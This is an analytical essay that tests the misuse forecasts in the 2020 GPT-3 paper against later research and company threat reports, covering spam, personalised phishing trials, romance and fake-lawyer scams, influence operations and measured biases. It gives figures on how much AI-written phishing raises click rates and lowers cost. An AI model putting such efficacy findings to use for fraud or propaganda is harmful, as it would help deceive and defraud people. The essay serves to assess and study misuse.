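# The GPT-3 paper's 2020 misuse forecasts checked against later events

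## What the paper said about misuse in May 2020

In May 2020 the AI company OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 in the paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word, so it can continue any text a user gives it. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. The main finding was that a model of this size could take on a new task, such as translation or arithmetic, from a few examples typed into it, with no further training. Outsiders could not yet use GPT-3, and Brown and colleagues promised readers only a collection of 500 unedited samples of its writing.

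Most of the paper is about test scores. Section 6 covers the model's effects on society: deliberate misuse, measurements of bias and, briefly, energy use. The part on misuse, Section 6.1, is about a page long and draws on a threat analysis by Ariel Herbert-Voss. The authors explained that they focused on harms to encourage others to study them, not because they thought the harms outweighed the benefits. Six of the statements in Section 6.1 are definite enough to compare with later events.

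### The detection experiment

Much of the worry in Section 6.1 comes from an experiment in Section 3.9.4, in which Girish Sastry and Amanda Askell tested whether ordinary readers could tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones. They gave GPT-3 three earlier news articles as examples, then had it write an article of about 200 words for each of 25 headlines and subtitles from the news site newser.com. Seven smaller versions of the model did the same. Each model wrote five articles per headline, and a script kept the one closest in length to the human original so that nobody could hand-pick the best one.

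The researchers recruited 718 people in the United States and dropped 97 who failed a check question, which left 621. Each model had a separate group of around 80 recruits. Every participant read 25 articles, about half written by people and half by the model, and rated each on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine". Guessing would give 50% correct, excluding "I don't know" answers.

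One group read articles from a deliberately bad control model and got 86% right, while the group reading GPT-3's articles got 52% right (95% confidence interval: 49% to 54%). Accuracy fell fairly steadily with model size, from 76% for the smallest version to 55% for one with 13 billion parameters, even though people spent longer on the larger models' articles. Only 12% of judgements were correct on one GPT-3 article, about a split in the United Methodist Church. A second round, with 160 new recruits, used 12 Reuters stories and machine-written articles of about 500 words. The results were similar, at 52% for GPT-3 and 88% for the control.

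In Section 6.1, Brown and colleagues called this result "a concerning milestone", but it is narrower than that phrase suggests. The researchers told participants not to look anything up, whereas readers on the open web can check for factual errors, which were one of the signs of machine-written text. Real editors had written the headlines. An article can also pass for a wire story without persuading readers or tricking them into revealing a password.

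GPT-3 needed much less human help than GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. When Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University first tested GPT-2's fake news on readers, they hand-picked the most readable three or four of every 20 outputs. Readers found these samples credible about 66% to 75% of the time, depending on the size of the model, according to OpenAI's report on GPT-2, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019). Readers detected GPT-3's output only at chance level, even though nobody had hand-picked the samples.

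### The six claims

Section 6.1 begins with a method from computer security, which is to identify threats, estimate each one's likelihood and potential damage, and combine the two into a measure of risk. It then discusses possible misuses, the people who might attempt them, and those people's incentives. It gives no numerical estimates of either likelihood or damage.

**Claim 1** is the broadest. The paper said that powerful language models could assist any socially harmful activity that depends on producing text. It listed six: misinformation, spam, phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or installing malicious software), abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent academic essays, and pretexting (inventing a false identity or story to win a victim's trust). Many of these activities need somebody to write passable prose, the paper argued, and a model that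 writes well enough removes that bottleneck. It gave no example of abusing governmental processes, but flooding a public consultation with invented comments would fit. Because the claim is only that models "could" assist such activities, a single case would confirm it. The list makes the claim more specific, since any of the six uses might have failed to appear.

The paper next sorted threat actors, the people or groups who set out to do harm, by skill and resources. **Claim 2** was that actors with low or moderate skill and resources were not an immediate threat, though "significant improvements in reliability could change this". OpenAI's staff based this on monitoring forums and chat groups where people discuss misinformation tactics, malware and computer fraud. TheySaw much discussion of misuse after GPT-2 came out in spring 2019, but since then they had seen fewer experiments and no successful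 deployment. The discussion had tended to follow press coverage.

Much of this assessment repeated one that OpenAI had published about six months earlier in its report on GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues, including Herbert-Voss, had already divided malicious actors into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier have little skill or money and may be motivated by politics or just curiosity. Those in the middle tier can program well enough to build a malicious product, such as a tool for web spam. The top tier consists of advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, often backed by a state. In the forums, the team found discussion of misuse but no direct misuse of GPT-2, no clear sharing of malicious code, and only a few explicit plans. The people discussing misuse seemed to understand little about machine learning. The team concluded that the lower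 tiers were "not as immediate" a threat as it had previously thought.

All of this evidence is about GPT-2. Nobody on those forums had been able to try GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. Petty criminals may have left GPT-2 alone mainly because it was a weak tool, and the authors partly conceded this by making their claim depend on reliability.

**Claim 3** is about advanced persistent threats (APTs). These groups do not discuss their operations openly, so OpenAI consulted professional threat analysts. The paper doesn't say who they were or how many. The analysts had seen no discernible change since GPT-2 in the kinds of operation that might gain from language models. They thought the models "may not be worth investing significant resources in" because nobody had convincingly shown that they were much better than existing ways of producing text, and because methods for controlling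 what a model writes about were at a very early stage.

The first reason fits poorly with the results of the detection experiment. A state that already employs writers may be content with text that is only as good as theirs, if it costs less. Solaiman and colleagues also wrote in the earlier report that they knew of several governments that had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, a detail Section 6.1 omits. The analysts may still have been right about actual operations, but a finding of "no discernible difference" depends heavily on who is looking, and the 2019 team had itself warned that APTs are notoriously hard to monitor.

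**Claim 4** is about cost. Each group has habitual tactics, and its choice of tactics depends on how cheaply and easily they scale. Phishing is popular with all the groups because it costs little, takes little effort and yields a lot. Brown and colleagues wrote that adding language models to existing tactics would "likely result in an even lower cost of deployment". Section 6.1 gives no probability more precise than "likely", and no figures for what a phishing campaign costs or how much of that cost is writing. If most of the money goes on lists of targets, web hosting and moving the proceeds, generating the text for free would save little.

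**Claim 5** is that unreliable output limits misuse. A language model picks each word partly at random, so its output varies from one run to the next. Developers can reduce this variation, for instance by letting the model choose only among the most probable next words, but the authors thought a model still could not perform consistently without human feedback. Their example was a social media disinformation bot that is reliable 99% of the time and incoherent the other 1%. Such a bot saves labour, but a person must still filter what it writes, which restricts how far the operation can grow.

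If the bot writes 10,000 posts a day, about 100 will be gibberish, and somebody has to read all 10,000 to find them. This limits the operator only if the operator minds the gibberish and no program can catch it. A spammer may not mind. In a follow-up study, Kreps and McCain had already replaced their hand-picking with a script that screened out common flaws in GPT-2's text. The script caught only some kinds of error, but it was a first step toward replacing the human who is necessary according to claim 5.

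In the last forecast, **claim 6**, the authors "suspect" that AI researchers will "eventually" develop models consistent and steerable enough to interest malicious actors more. They had decent grounds, since the GPT-2 report had listed several systems from 2019 that gave users more control over the text, including a model from the software company Salesforce that takes codes for style and genre. The report had also said more than Section 6.1 about how the change might happen. Solaiman and colleagues expected that, because consistent output without much human oversight was still difficult, someone would have an incentive to build a public service that generated text at scale. They warned that such easy interfaces can enable malicious use by people with no particular skill, and called this a substantial threat whose timing was hard to predict.

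### What would count for or against them

The GPT-3 paper gives no probabilities for these claims, so they can't be scored the way weather forecasts are. It is also vague about timing, with "not immediate" in one place and "eventually" in another. Claims 2, 3 and 5 describe the models of 2020, while claim 6 predicts that the weakness behind those claims will pass. A wave of AI-written fraud in 2025, for example, would not refute claim 2, because it is roughly what one would expect from claims 2 and 6 together. The forecasts are therefore hard to prove wrong, and dates matter a great deal in checking them.

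| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models could aid any harm that relies on text, including the six named | Real cases of all six, with a model doing writing that people used to do | No real cases of one of the six, years after good models became widely available |
| 2. Low- and mid-skilled actors are not an immediate threat, but better reliability could change this | Little working misuse in the first year or two, then growth as models improve | Successful misuse by such people soon after May 2020, or no growth once models became reliable |
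| 3. State-backed groups show no change since GPT-2, and heavy investment may not be worth it to them | No use, or only light trials, while models stayed near GPT-3's level | Signs that such a group was already relying on language models around 2020 |
| 4. Models make existing tactics cheaper, phishing above all | Lower cost or less time per victim at the same rate of success | Savings on writing too small to affect the cost of a campaign |
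| 5. A human must filter the output, which limits scale | Operators who still check drafts, or bots that give themselves away when nobody does | Large operations that run well without anyone reading the output |
| 6. Models will eventually be steady and steerable enough to interest malicious actors more | Better control over models, followed by more use among malicious actors | Better control with no rise in interest |

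Claim 6 also has no deadline, only the word "eventually," so no amount of waiting could have proved it wrong. One can still ask how soon it came true, and whether greater control over the models attracted malicious actors or whether lower prices or a simpler interface did.

### The evidence available for a check

Much of what is publicly known about AI misuse comes from threat reports, in which a company describes misuse it found and stopped on its own service. OpenAI began publishing them in February 2024, nearly four years after the GPT-3 paper. The period that matters most to claims 2 and 3 came before OpenAI's reports, so the evidence for it has to come from researchers and journalists.

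By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). A year later, its *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described two more, one Russian and one Iranian. These are case studies, and a company naturally writes up the cases it finds notable. The 40 published networks are therefore a minimum, and we can't tell from them how much misuse there was or whether it rose from one year to the next.

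A company also sees only what passes through its own service. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, and its maker can't see what it writes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the campaign apparently went ahead without it. OpenAI learned of this only because the same user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which also described the use of AI models running on the group's own machines.

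The effect of an operation is even harder to establish. In the same document, OpenAI described a romance scam, very probably run from Cambodia, whose operators seemed to be dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. Those figures came from what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not verify them. The effect of propaganda can't be measured in money at all. AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but whether the campaigns change public opinion remains an open question, as DiResta noted in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026).

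Other sources fill some of these gaps but have their own faults. Databases of AI incidents draw on media coverage, so they miss incidents the media didn't report and give too much weight to large, English-speaking AI companies, a limitation that *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) acknowledges in its own data. Crime statistics are broader but seldom isolate AI's role. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes this point about cyberattacks, noting that a recorded increase might reflect help from AI or better detection by defenders.

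These faults do not affect all six claims equally. One well-documented case is enough to show that a harm in claim 1 is possible, and threat reports are a good source of such cases. Claims 2 and 3 are harder to check because both say that little was happening, and an absence of reported cases is much weaker evidence, especially for the groups in claim 3, which are the best at hiding. Another problem is that OpenAI both made the forecasts and wrote a good part of the later record. For claim 4, the reports seldom give the cost of a campaign with and without a model. They are more useful for claim 5, because when an operator pastes drafts into a chatbot for correction, the company can see how much of the work a person is still doing.

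## 2020 to early 2023: the first evidence on misuse and bias

### Controlled access

On June 11, 2020, within weeks of the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI began letting selected outsiders use the model through an application programming interface (API). Customers sent text over the internet and got back the model's continuation, while the model stayed on OpenAI's computers. With GPT-2, by contrast, the company had released larger and larger versions, seen no significant misuse, and then let anyone download the full model, according to its later comment to a US government agency.

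OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 through an API instead of releasing the model. The sales would pay for research. The models were so large that few organisations could have run them. And a company that controls access can respond to misuse, but can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. OpenAI reviewed every app built on the API before it went live, and promised to cut off anyone who used the API for harassment, spam, radicalization or astroturfing (faking grassroots support). By September 22, when OpenAI (2020) announced that it was licensing GPT-3 to Microsoft, tens of thousands had applied for access to the API.

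These controls make the evidence from the next two years hard to interpret. Claim 2 was that low- and mid-skilled actors posed no immediate threat because the models were still unreliable. If these actors did little with GPT-3, the reason may instead be that OpenAI hadn't given them access.

Outsiders also had little chance to learn how GPT-3 was being used, because only OpenAI could see what its customers typed. Its access programme for academics started with very few researchers and gave priority to work on fairness and representation, so only a handful of outside teams studied misuse.

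### What outside researchers expected

One of those teams worked at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, in a centre on terrorism and extremism. The centre had already made GPT-2 write like a white supremacist by training it for 10 to 12 hours on the manifestos of mass shooters, after which everything it produced sounded like a manifesto. In September 2020, McGuffie and Newhouse reported in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* that GPT-3 needed only a few lines of example text.

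Their clearest demonstration concerned QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a satanic elite. The theory is named after an anonymous poster, and when the researchers asked GPT-3 whether this poster was really a military intelligence official, it answered that there was no evidence. They then put three conspiratorial questions and answers before the same question, and GPT-3 answered yes. It also wrote new threads in the style of Iron March, a defunct neo-Nazi forum, and antisemitic text in Russian from English prompts. McGuffie and Newhouse took each sample from their first or second attempt to avoid picking only the best ones.

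This undercuts part of claim 3, which rested partly on the difficulty of controlling what a model writes. Four months later, three examples were enough to control the slant of GPT-3's answers. The GPT-3 paper's main finding was that the model could pick up a task from a few examples, so the authors should perhaps have been more cautious on this point.

McGuffie and Newhouse judged the samples by how closely they resembled real extremist writing, which doesn't establish that the samples would recruit anyone. They considered OpenAI's safeguards strong but worried about an unregulated copy of GPT-3, which they thought extremists could probably exploit with little experimentation.

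The following month, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss GPT-3. According to the summary by Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), some guessed that the developer of such a model might have only six to nine months before others reproduced it. Participants disagreed about disinformation. One pointed out that photography and Photoshop had raised similar fears, and that human writers might still be cheaper. Others thought automation would cost far less than training and paying people.

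Five months after the paper, specialists thus disagreed about claim 4, that language models would likely make existing tactics cheaper. The participants agreed that somebody should measure the costs. They left open, among other questions, whether to worry more about profit-driven actors producing masses of low-grade spam or about states producing persuasive propaganda.

In May 2021 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Truth, Lies and Automation*, the most thorough outside test of the period. Its researchers, who had free access to GPT-3 from OpenAI, tried the model on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns, from writing tweets on a set theme to inventing conspiracy theories and changing readers' minds.

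GPT-3 did best at short messages, such as tweets denying climate change, and needed little human help with them. Longer pieces contained more errors. One draft article, about a protest near the White House in June 2020, mentioned a "Mayor Trump". After an editor fixed such mistakes, most of the CSET colleagues who read the article found it hard to tell whether a person or a machine had written it, according to Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of ‘Dangerous’ Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale* (2021). The team also had GPT-3 rewrite five Associated Press stories with a political slant. The results seemed less authentic than real articles, but the researchers thought them good enough for social media or for planting fake stories.

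In the persuasion test, respondents read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and the researchers had selected. The share of respondents who opposed US sanctions on China doubled after they read messages against the sanctions. Press accounts put the sample at 1,171 Americans (Dunhill (2021), in *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input*) or around 1,700 participants (Infosecurity Magazine (2021)). A doubling is a large effect for five short messages, but the researchers measured it immediately afterwards, and one of them, Micah Musser, stressed that nobody knew how long it would last.

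CSET's results fit claim 5 fairly well, since GPT-3 worked best with a person choosing and correcting its output. CSET wrote that no existing system could replace all of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that interfered in the 2016 US election, according to Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021). But choosing among drafts takes far less time than writing them. The researchers imagined a campaign in which a few managers, with no team of writers, instruct a machine and pick its best work. Claim 5 may therefore be right that a person is still needed but overstate how much this limits the operation.

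On claim 3, CSET was more worried than OpenAI's analysts had been. It judged that governments such as China's and Russia's could easily deploy a model like GPT-3, and that finding the computing power to train and run one would be harder but almost certainly possible. Andrew Lohn, another of the researchers, told a security conference that the cost of a large campaign was prohibitive for an individual hacker but "not a big deal for powerful nation-states", as Infosecurity Magazine quoted him. Lohn also thought a campaign would struggle to create enough fake accounts to spread its messages, which better text does not make cheaper.

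This evidence concerned what GPT-3 could do. When asked in 2021 whether anyone was already using language models for disinformation outside the laboratory, Musser replied that people could only guess.

### What OpenAI saw

OpenAI had a better view of misuse, and in March 2022 it described some of what it had seen in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, a short review of nearly two years of selling access to its models. The company had mainly feared influence operations, and built its rules and monitoring around risks such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, its model for writing code.

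By then OpenAI had detected and stopped "hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3, for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. Its two examples were spam promoting dubious medical products and users having the model act out racist fantasies. OpenAI had either not anticipated such uses or not expected them to be so common. It concluded that misuse often takes different forms from those developers fear most, and it changed its monitoring to match the cases it was finding.

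Spam should not have come as a surprise, because it is one of the six uses named in claim 1 and OpenAI had banned it from the API on the first day. The company ranked the threats wrongly, but Section 6.1 of the paper doesn't rank them. The racist role-play is harder to match to the paper's forecasts. It isn't one of the six listed uses and, unlike most of them, it doesn't require deceiving a victim.

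OpenAI capped how much text GPT-3 could produce at once because past influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to suspect that short posts boosting misleading content might be the greater danger, which agrees with CSET's finding that GPT-3 was best at writing tweets.

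Hundreds of people tried to misuse GPT-3 within two years, more than the forum monitoring of 2019 and 2020 suggested. OpenAI didn't say how many of them succeeded before it stopped them, how many customers it had in total, or how the cases divided between spam and propaganda, and it was still looking into ways of sharing such statistics. As evidence against claim 2, the review is good evidence that petty misuse had begun but weak evidence that it did much damage. It provides almost no evidence about claim 3, because a government with its own model would never have appeared in OpenAI's records.

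### Open models and a firmer forecast

By the time of the review, OpenAI had dropped its waiting list and other organisations were catching up. In April 2021, eleven months after the GPT-3 paper, Huawei announced a Chinese-language model with 200 billion parameters, trained with only about a fifth as much computation as GPT-3. In July 2022 the BigScience project released BLOOM, which has as many parameters as GPT-3 and can be downloaded by anyone. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) gives these dates. The workshop's guess of six to nine months was therefore somewhat too short, but a developer's control over access turned out to be temporary.

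In 2022, a researcher showed what one person could do without that control. He trained a model further on posts from the anonymous message board 4chan, named the result GPT-4chan, and ran it as a bot that made more than 30,000 posts there. Because the original model was openly available, no company could refuse his request or close his account.

This was a provocation by someone who understood machine learning, so it is poor evidence about ordinary criminals, but it is relevant to claim 5. At the 1% failure rate in the GPT-3 paper's example, about 300 of the 30,000 posts would be incoherent, which would hardly matter on a board full of abuse and non sequiturs.

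Goldstein and colleagues also described two tests of a less noticed item in claim 1, the abuse of governmental processes. In October 2019, seven months before the GPT-3 paper, Idaho asked the public to comment on a change to Medicaid, its health insurance programme for people with low incomes. A Harvard medical student used GPT-2 to write comments and submitted them as if they came from ordinary citizens. Volunteers in a follow-up survey could not tell them from comments written by people.

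In a later experiment, Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails, half written by GPT-3 and half by students, to 7,132 state legislators. On some topics the legislators answered GPT-3's emails slightly less often, and on others there was no detectable difference. Both cases were research, not attacks, but they are stronger evidence than a survey because they took place in real political processes.

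The report by Goldstein and colleagues, published in January 2023, grew out of a workshop that OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and CSET held with 30 experts in October 2021. Its central forecast is much firmer than the doubts in claim 3. Goldstein and colleagues had "high confidence" that the models would be useful for influence operations, and thought propagandists would very likely adopt them. They believed no reasonable countermeasure could fully prevent this.

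The later forecasts were also more specific about how the change would come about. Cheaper text would draw in more propagandists and favour firms that run campaigns for hire. Campaigns would be harder to detect, because investigators often catch them when many accounts paste the same message, and a model can word every message differently. Chatbots might also argue with targets one at a time. The 2020 paper had named phishing, spam and disinformation but described no mechanism beyond lower cost and less labour.

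The tone was firmer partly because the technology had become cheaper. OpenAI had spent millions of dollars training GPT-3 in 2020, while in 2022 MosaicML trained a model of similar quality for under $500,000. Goldstein and colleagues expected models to become more usable, reliable and efficient, which restates claim 6 with an emphasis on ease of use. One of their "critical unknowns" was when the public would get easy tools for generating text, but OpenAI had released ChatGPT two months before the report came out.

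### Bias

Section 6.2 of the GPT-3 paper reports measurements of bias in the 2020 model, not forecasts of misuse, so none of the six claims comes from it. Later research can show whether newer models have similar biases, but such findings would not confirm a prediction.

To test for gender bias, Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 openings such as "The detective was a" and compared how likely the next word was to indicate a woman or a man. Of the 388 occupations tested, 83% leaned male. Legislator, banker and professor emeritus leaned strongly male, while midwife, nurse and receptionist leaned female.

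The GPT-3 paper summarised the gap between female and male words by averaging log(P(female) / P(male)) across occupations. Zero would mean no lean on average, and a negative number means a lean toward men. The average was −1.11. The paper doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, but if it is the natural logarithm, as is usual in this field, female words were about a third as likely as male ones for a typical occupation (e^−1.11 ≈ 0.33).

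Adding "competent" to the prompts, as in "The competent detective was a", tilted the model further toward male words. The average fell to −2.14, which makes female words less than an eighth as likely as male ones. With "incompetent" the average was −1.15, almost the same as with no adjective.

For race, the team had each model complete phrases such as "The Black man was very" 800 times, then scored the accompanying words as positive or negative using a standard word list. "Asian" ranked highest in three of the seven models they analysed, and "Black" ranked lowest in five. The team cautioned that their prompts had explicitly brought up race, so the results don't show what a model writes unprompted. They also warned that scoring single words can mislead, since a passage about slavery will contain many negative words whatever its attitude to the people in it.

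The religion test used the same approach. "Violent", "terrorism" and "terrorist" appeared with Islam more often than with other religions, and were among the 40 words most associated with it. Brown and colleagues called the whole analysis preliminary and said their choice of categories was subjective.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also tentatively suggests that larger models may be more robust where bias can cause errors. The preliminary evidence comes from a test in which a model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. GPT-3 got 64% right, more than any smaller version. When the pronoun referred to the person with the named occupation, GPT-3 did better with female pronouns (82%) than with male ones (77%), while nearly all the smaller models did better with male pronouns. The gaps between racial groups also narrowed slightly in the larger models. These results are thin support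 for a general rule, since the same large model leaned male for 83% of occupations.

OpenAI's 2022 review helps explain the results. The company had at first regarded GPT-3 as an internal research project, so it had filtered toxic material out of the training data less aggressively than it might have. In the review, OpenAI also criticised existing tests as too narrow, citing one that measures only occupational gender bias. Bias can also help a propagandist. When CSET asked GPT-3 for messages to divide particular groups, it produced stereotypes and racist language.

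The best-known early follow-up examined the finding on Islam further. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (2021), Abubakar Abid, Maheen Farooqi and James Zou had GPT-3 complete the phrase "Two Muslims walked into a". Violence featured in 66% of the completions, far more than for other religious groups. Putting positive adjectives about Muslims before the phrase reduced this to 20% at best, which was still higher than for the other groups. This is stronger evidence of a harmful association than the GPT-3 paper had offered, because a full sentence shows more than a count of nearby words.

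Developers have since trained their models to avoid openly prejudiced answers, so a test like Abid's may no longer reveal much. Xuechunzi Bai, Angelina Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations*, therefore adapted a method from psychology. They had eight models, including GPT-4, pair words with social groups and make choices between people. The models showed widespread stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, such as linking race with weapons and gender with science, even though they did well on direct questions about prejudice. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the effect may well differ in models from late 2026. Still, GPT-4 was far more capable than GPT-3, and its results give little support to the hope that bias fades as models improve.

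## Late 2022 to 2026: spam, phishing, fraud and other everyday misuse

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two and a half years after the GPT-3 paper. Before that, a spammer who wanted a language model needed an account on OpenAI's API or the skill to run an open model. ChatGPT was free and answered requests written in plain language in a chat window. It was close to the easy public service that Solaiman and colleagues had warned about in 2019, and its model followed instructions more reliably than the 2020 version of GPT-3.

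Claim 2 was that the threat from low- and mid-skilled actors was "not immediate." When that stopped being true depends on what counts as a threat. By March 2022 OpenAI had caught hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3, some of them for spam. The first evidence of large-scale misuse comes from email sent after ChatGPT's release.

### Spam

The best measurement comes from *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (2025), by Hao, Tran and colleagues at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda. They analysed hundreds of thousands of malicious or unsolicited emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025.

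Nobody can be certain whether a person or a model wrote a particular email, so the researchers assumed that people had written nearly all emails sent before ChatGPT's release. They counted a detector's false alarms on those older emails to measure how often it mistook human writing for a model's. They calibrated three detectors this way and also tested them on emails that the team had generated.

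All three detectors showed a steady rise after November 2022. Using the most precise one, the team estimated that by April 2025 language models were writing at least 51% of spam. The figure was 14% for business email compromise, a fraud in which the attacker typically emails a senior employee, such as the finance chief, to ask for a payment. The gap makes sense if writing is the main constraint, as claim 1 supposes. Spammers need a constant supply of new text, whereas someone impersonating a supplier needs a few good emails and a lot of knowledge about the company.

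The assumption about older emails isn't quite right, because some spammers had used GPT-3 before ChatGPT existed. But any machine-written emails in the older sample would make the detectors look less accurate than they were, and so push the estimates down. It matters more that most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken, and that the data contain only what Barracuda caught, which leaves out messages good enough to get past it. The estimates also cover only the share of spam that was machine-written, so they don't show whether the total amount of spam grew.

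Spammers also hadn't changed their methods much. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that the machine-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the human ones, but conveyed no more urgency. Some attackers seemed to be sending reworded versions of one message to see which worked best. Wei Hao, the lead author, said that attackers were mainly using AI to write better emails rather than to change their strategies (Wang, 2025: *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*).

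If spam counts as a threat, claim 2's "not immediate" had clearly expired by April 2025, and probably well before.

### Phishing

Researchers can measure a phishing email's success directly, by whether the recipient clicks. The most widely repeated figures come from a small trial in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026). Spear phishing means tailoring each message to its recipient. The trial used models from 2024, mainly GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the final paper came out in February 2026.

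The researchers recruited 101 people around universities for what they described as a study of targeted marketing emails. Their program searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote an email tailored to it. Of those who received an ordinary scam email, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails and 56% for AI emails produced with human help.

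If the four groups were about equal in size, each had only about 25 people, so the true rate behind the 54% result could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 73%. The trial therefore shows that the automated emails worked better than the ordinary scam, but not that they matched the experts. The participants had also told the researchers their field and where they worked or studied, which made it easier for the program to find the right person.

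These figures have since been widely repeated. Microsoft's 2025 security report gave a 54% click rate for AI-automated phishing, a 4.5-fold increase. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* reported the same 54%, the 12% for conventional emails, and a fifty-fold rise in profits, the same increase Heiding and colleagues had calculated for large campaigns. The click rates very probably come from the same 101 people, so the repetitions shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

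A much larger trial gave lower numbers. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university, starting with only their email addresses. Open-weight models running on the researchers' own machines wrote the personalised emails.

| Type of email | Heiding and colleagues, 101 people | Czybik and colleagues, 7,741 people |
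|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | not tested | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised by AI with human help | 56% | not tested |
| Written by a human expert for the trial | 54% | 24.2% |

In the larger trial, the human expert was more than twice as successful as the AI, although only 99 people received the expert's emails. The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered the click rates. It had also let the emails bypass its spam filter, which probably raised them. We can't tell from either trial what share of people would click in an ordinary week.

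Czybik and colleagues concluded that personalising emails with AI almost triples the click rate. This estimate seems too high because employees with no public information online could receive only generic emails, and they clicked less often than their colleagues. Among staff with a public profile, generic emails had click rates of 3.3% to 7.6%, depending on the group. The rate for personalised emails was somewhat less than twice as high, though each of these comparison groups had only about 100 people.

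The trials tested what AI can do for phishers but didn't measure how many use it. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) noted that there seemed to be no drastic increase in phishing attributed to language models after ChatGPT's release, though one might have expected a surge in reported attacks. Heiding and colleagues cite FBI data in which phishing incidents more than tripled between 2019 and 2023, but that period began three years before ChatGPT, so the data don't show whether language models contributed to the increase.

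### Romance scams and fake lawyers

Pretexting takes more writing than phishing because a scammer may have to keep up a false identity for weeks. One example is a Cambodian romance scam, reported by OpenAI in February 2026, that posed as a dating agency for Indonesian men. Its advertisements led to a chatbot playing a flirtatious receptionist. Human workers using ChatGPT, along with more automation, then took over and pressed the victim to pay for a series of invented "missions". The scammers also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and to write daily reports estimating how much more money they could extract from each target.

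A second operation, also very likely from Cambodia, preyed on people who had already lost money to fraud. Its operators invented at least six law firms, impersonated real lawyers and the FBI's internet crime unit, and offered to recover the losses for an advance fee. They most often used ChatGPT to translate messages and make their replies sound like an American lawyer's, but they also used it to produce a fake bar association card. The FBI issued a public warning about the scam. Based on the scammers' own unverified messages to ChatGPT, victims may have lost thousands of dollars each.

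Both are real cases of pretexting, so they support claim 1. They also show that people can now use AI to hold a long and fairly natural conversation in a language they don't speak, a benefit that the GPT-3 paper's section on misuse never mentioned. But scammers also need a way to reach victims. OpenAI thought targeted advertising had been a key driver of engagement in the dating scam, and that how scams were distributed played a significant role in whether they succeeded, however much AI they used.

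In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a similar case in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The operations the company had disrupted since December 2025 included a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud users.

### Essays and public comments

Claim 1 also included fraudulent academic essays and the abuse of legal and governmental processes. Few people dispute that some students hand in a chatbot's essay as their own, but it is hard to say how many. Courses have different rules on AI, so a survey of how many students use it does not measure cheating, and a count of proven misconduct leaves out students who weren't caught. The method that Hao and colleagues used for spam could help, since universities have plenty of essays from before November 2022. It would estimate how much of the writing came from a model, but not how much of that broke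 the rules.

Misuse is similarly hard to identify in comments to regulators. A citizen who asks ChatGPT to draft a sincere objection to a new rule isn't misusing it. Submitting comments under the names of people who never agreed to them is fraud, but an agency may have to contact those people to find out. The experiments with Medicaid comments in Idaho and emails to state legislators are enough to support the "could" in claim 1, but they can't show how often people do this outside experiments.

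### Old tactics at a lower price

The German trial allows a rough check of claim 4, on lower costs. The human expert spent seven minutes on each email, five on research and two on writing. At $15 an hour, that is $1.75 per email, or about $7 per click at a success rate of 24.2%. The AI's emails had a lower success rate, 10.0%, but cost only about $0.03 each, or $0.30 per click. Even if the human earned only $2 an hour, a click would cost close to a dollar, still well above the AI's cost.

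The saving applies only to personalised emails, however. A phisher who sends one generic message to thousands of people already spends almost nothing on writing, and the AI's generic email did no better than the human one. Language models therefore make personalised phishing, which takes more work, affordable on a mass scale, but they do little for the cheap, indiscriminate phishing that Brown and colleagues seem to have had in mind. The calculation also leaves out a campaign's costs beyond research and writing.

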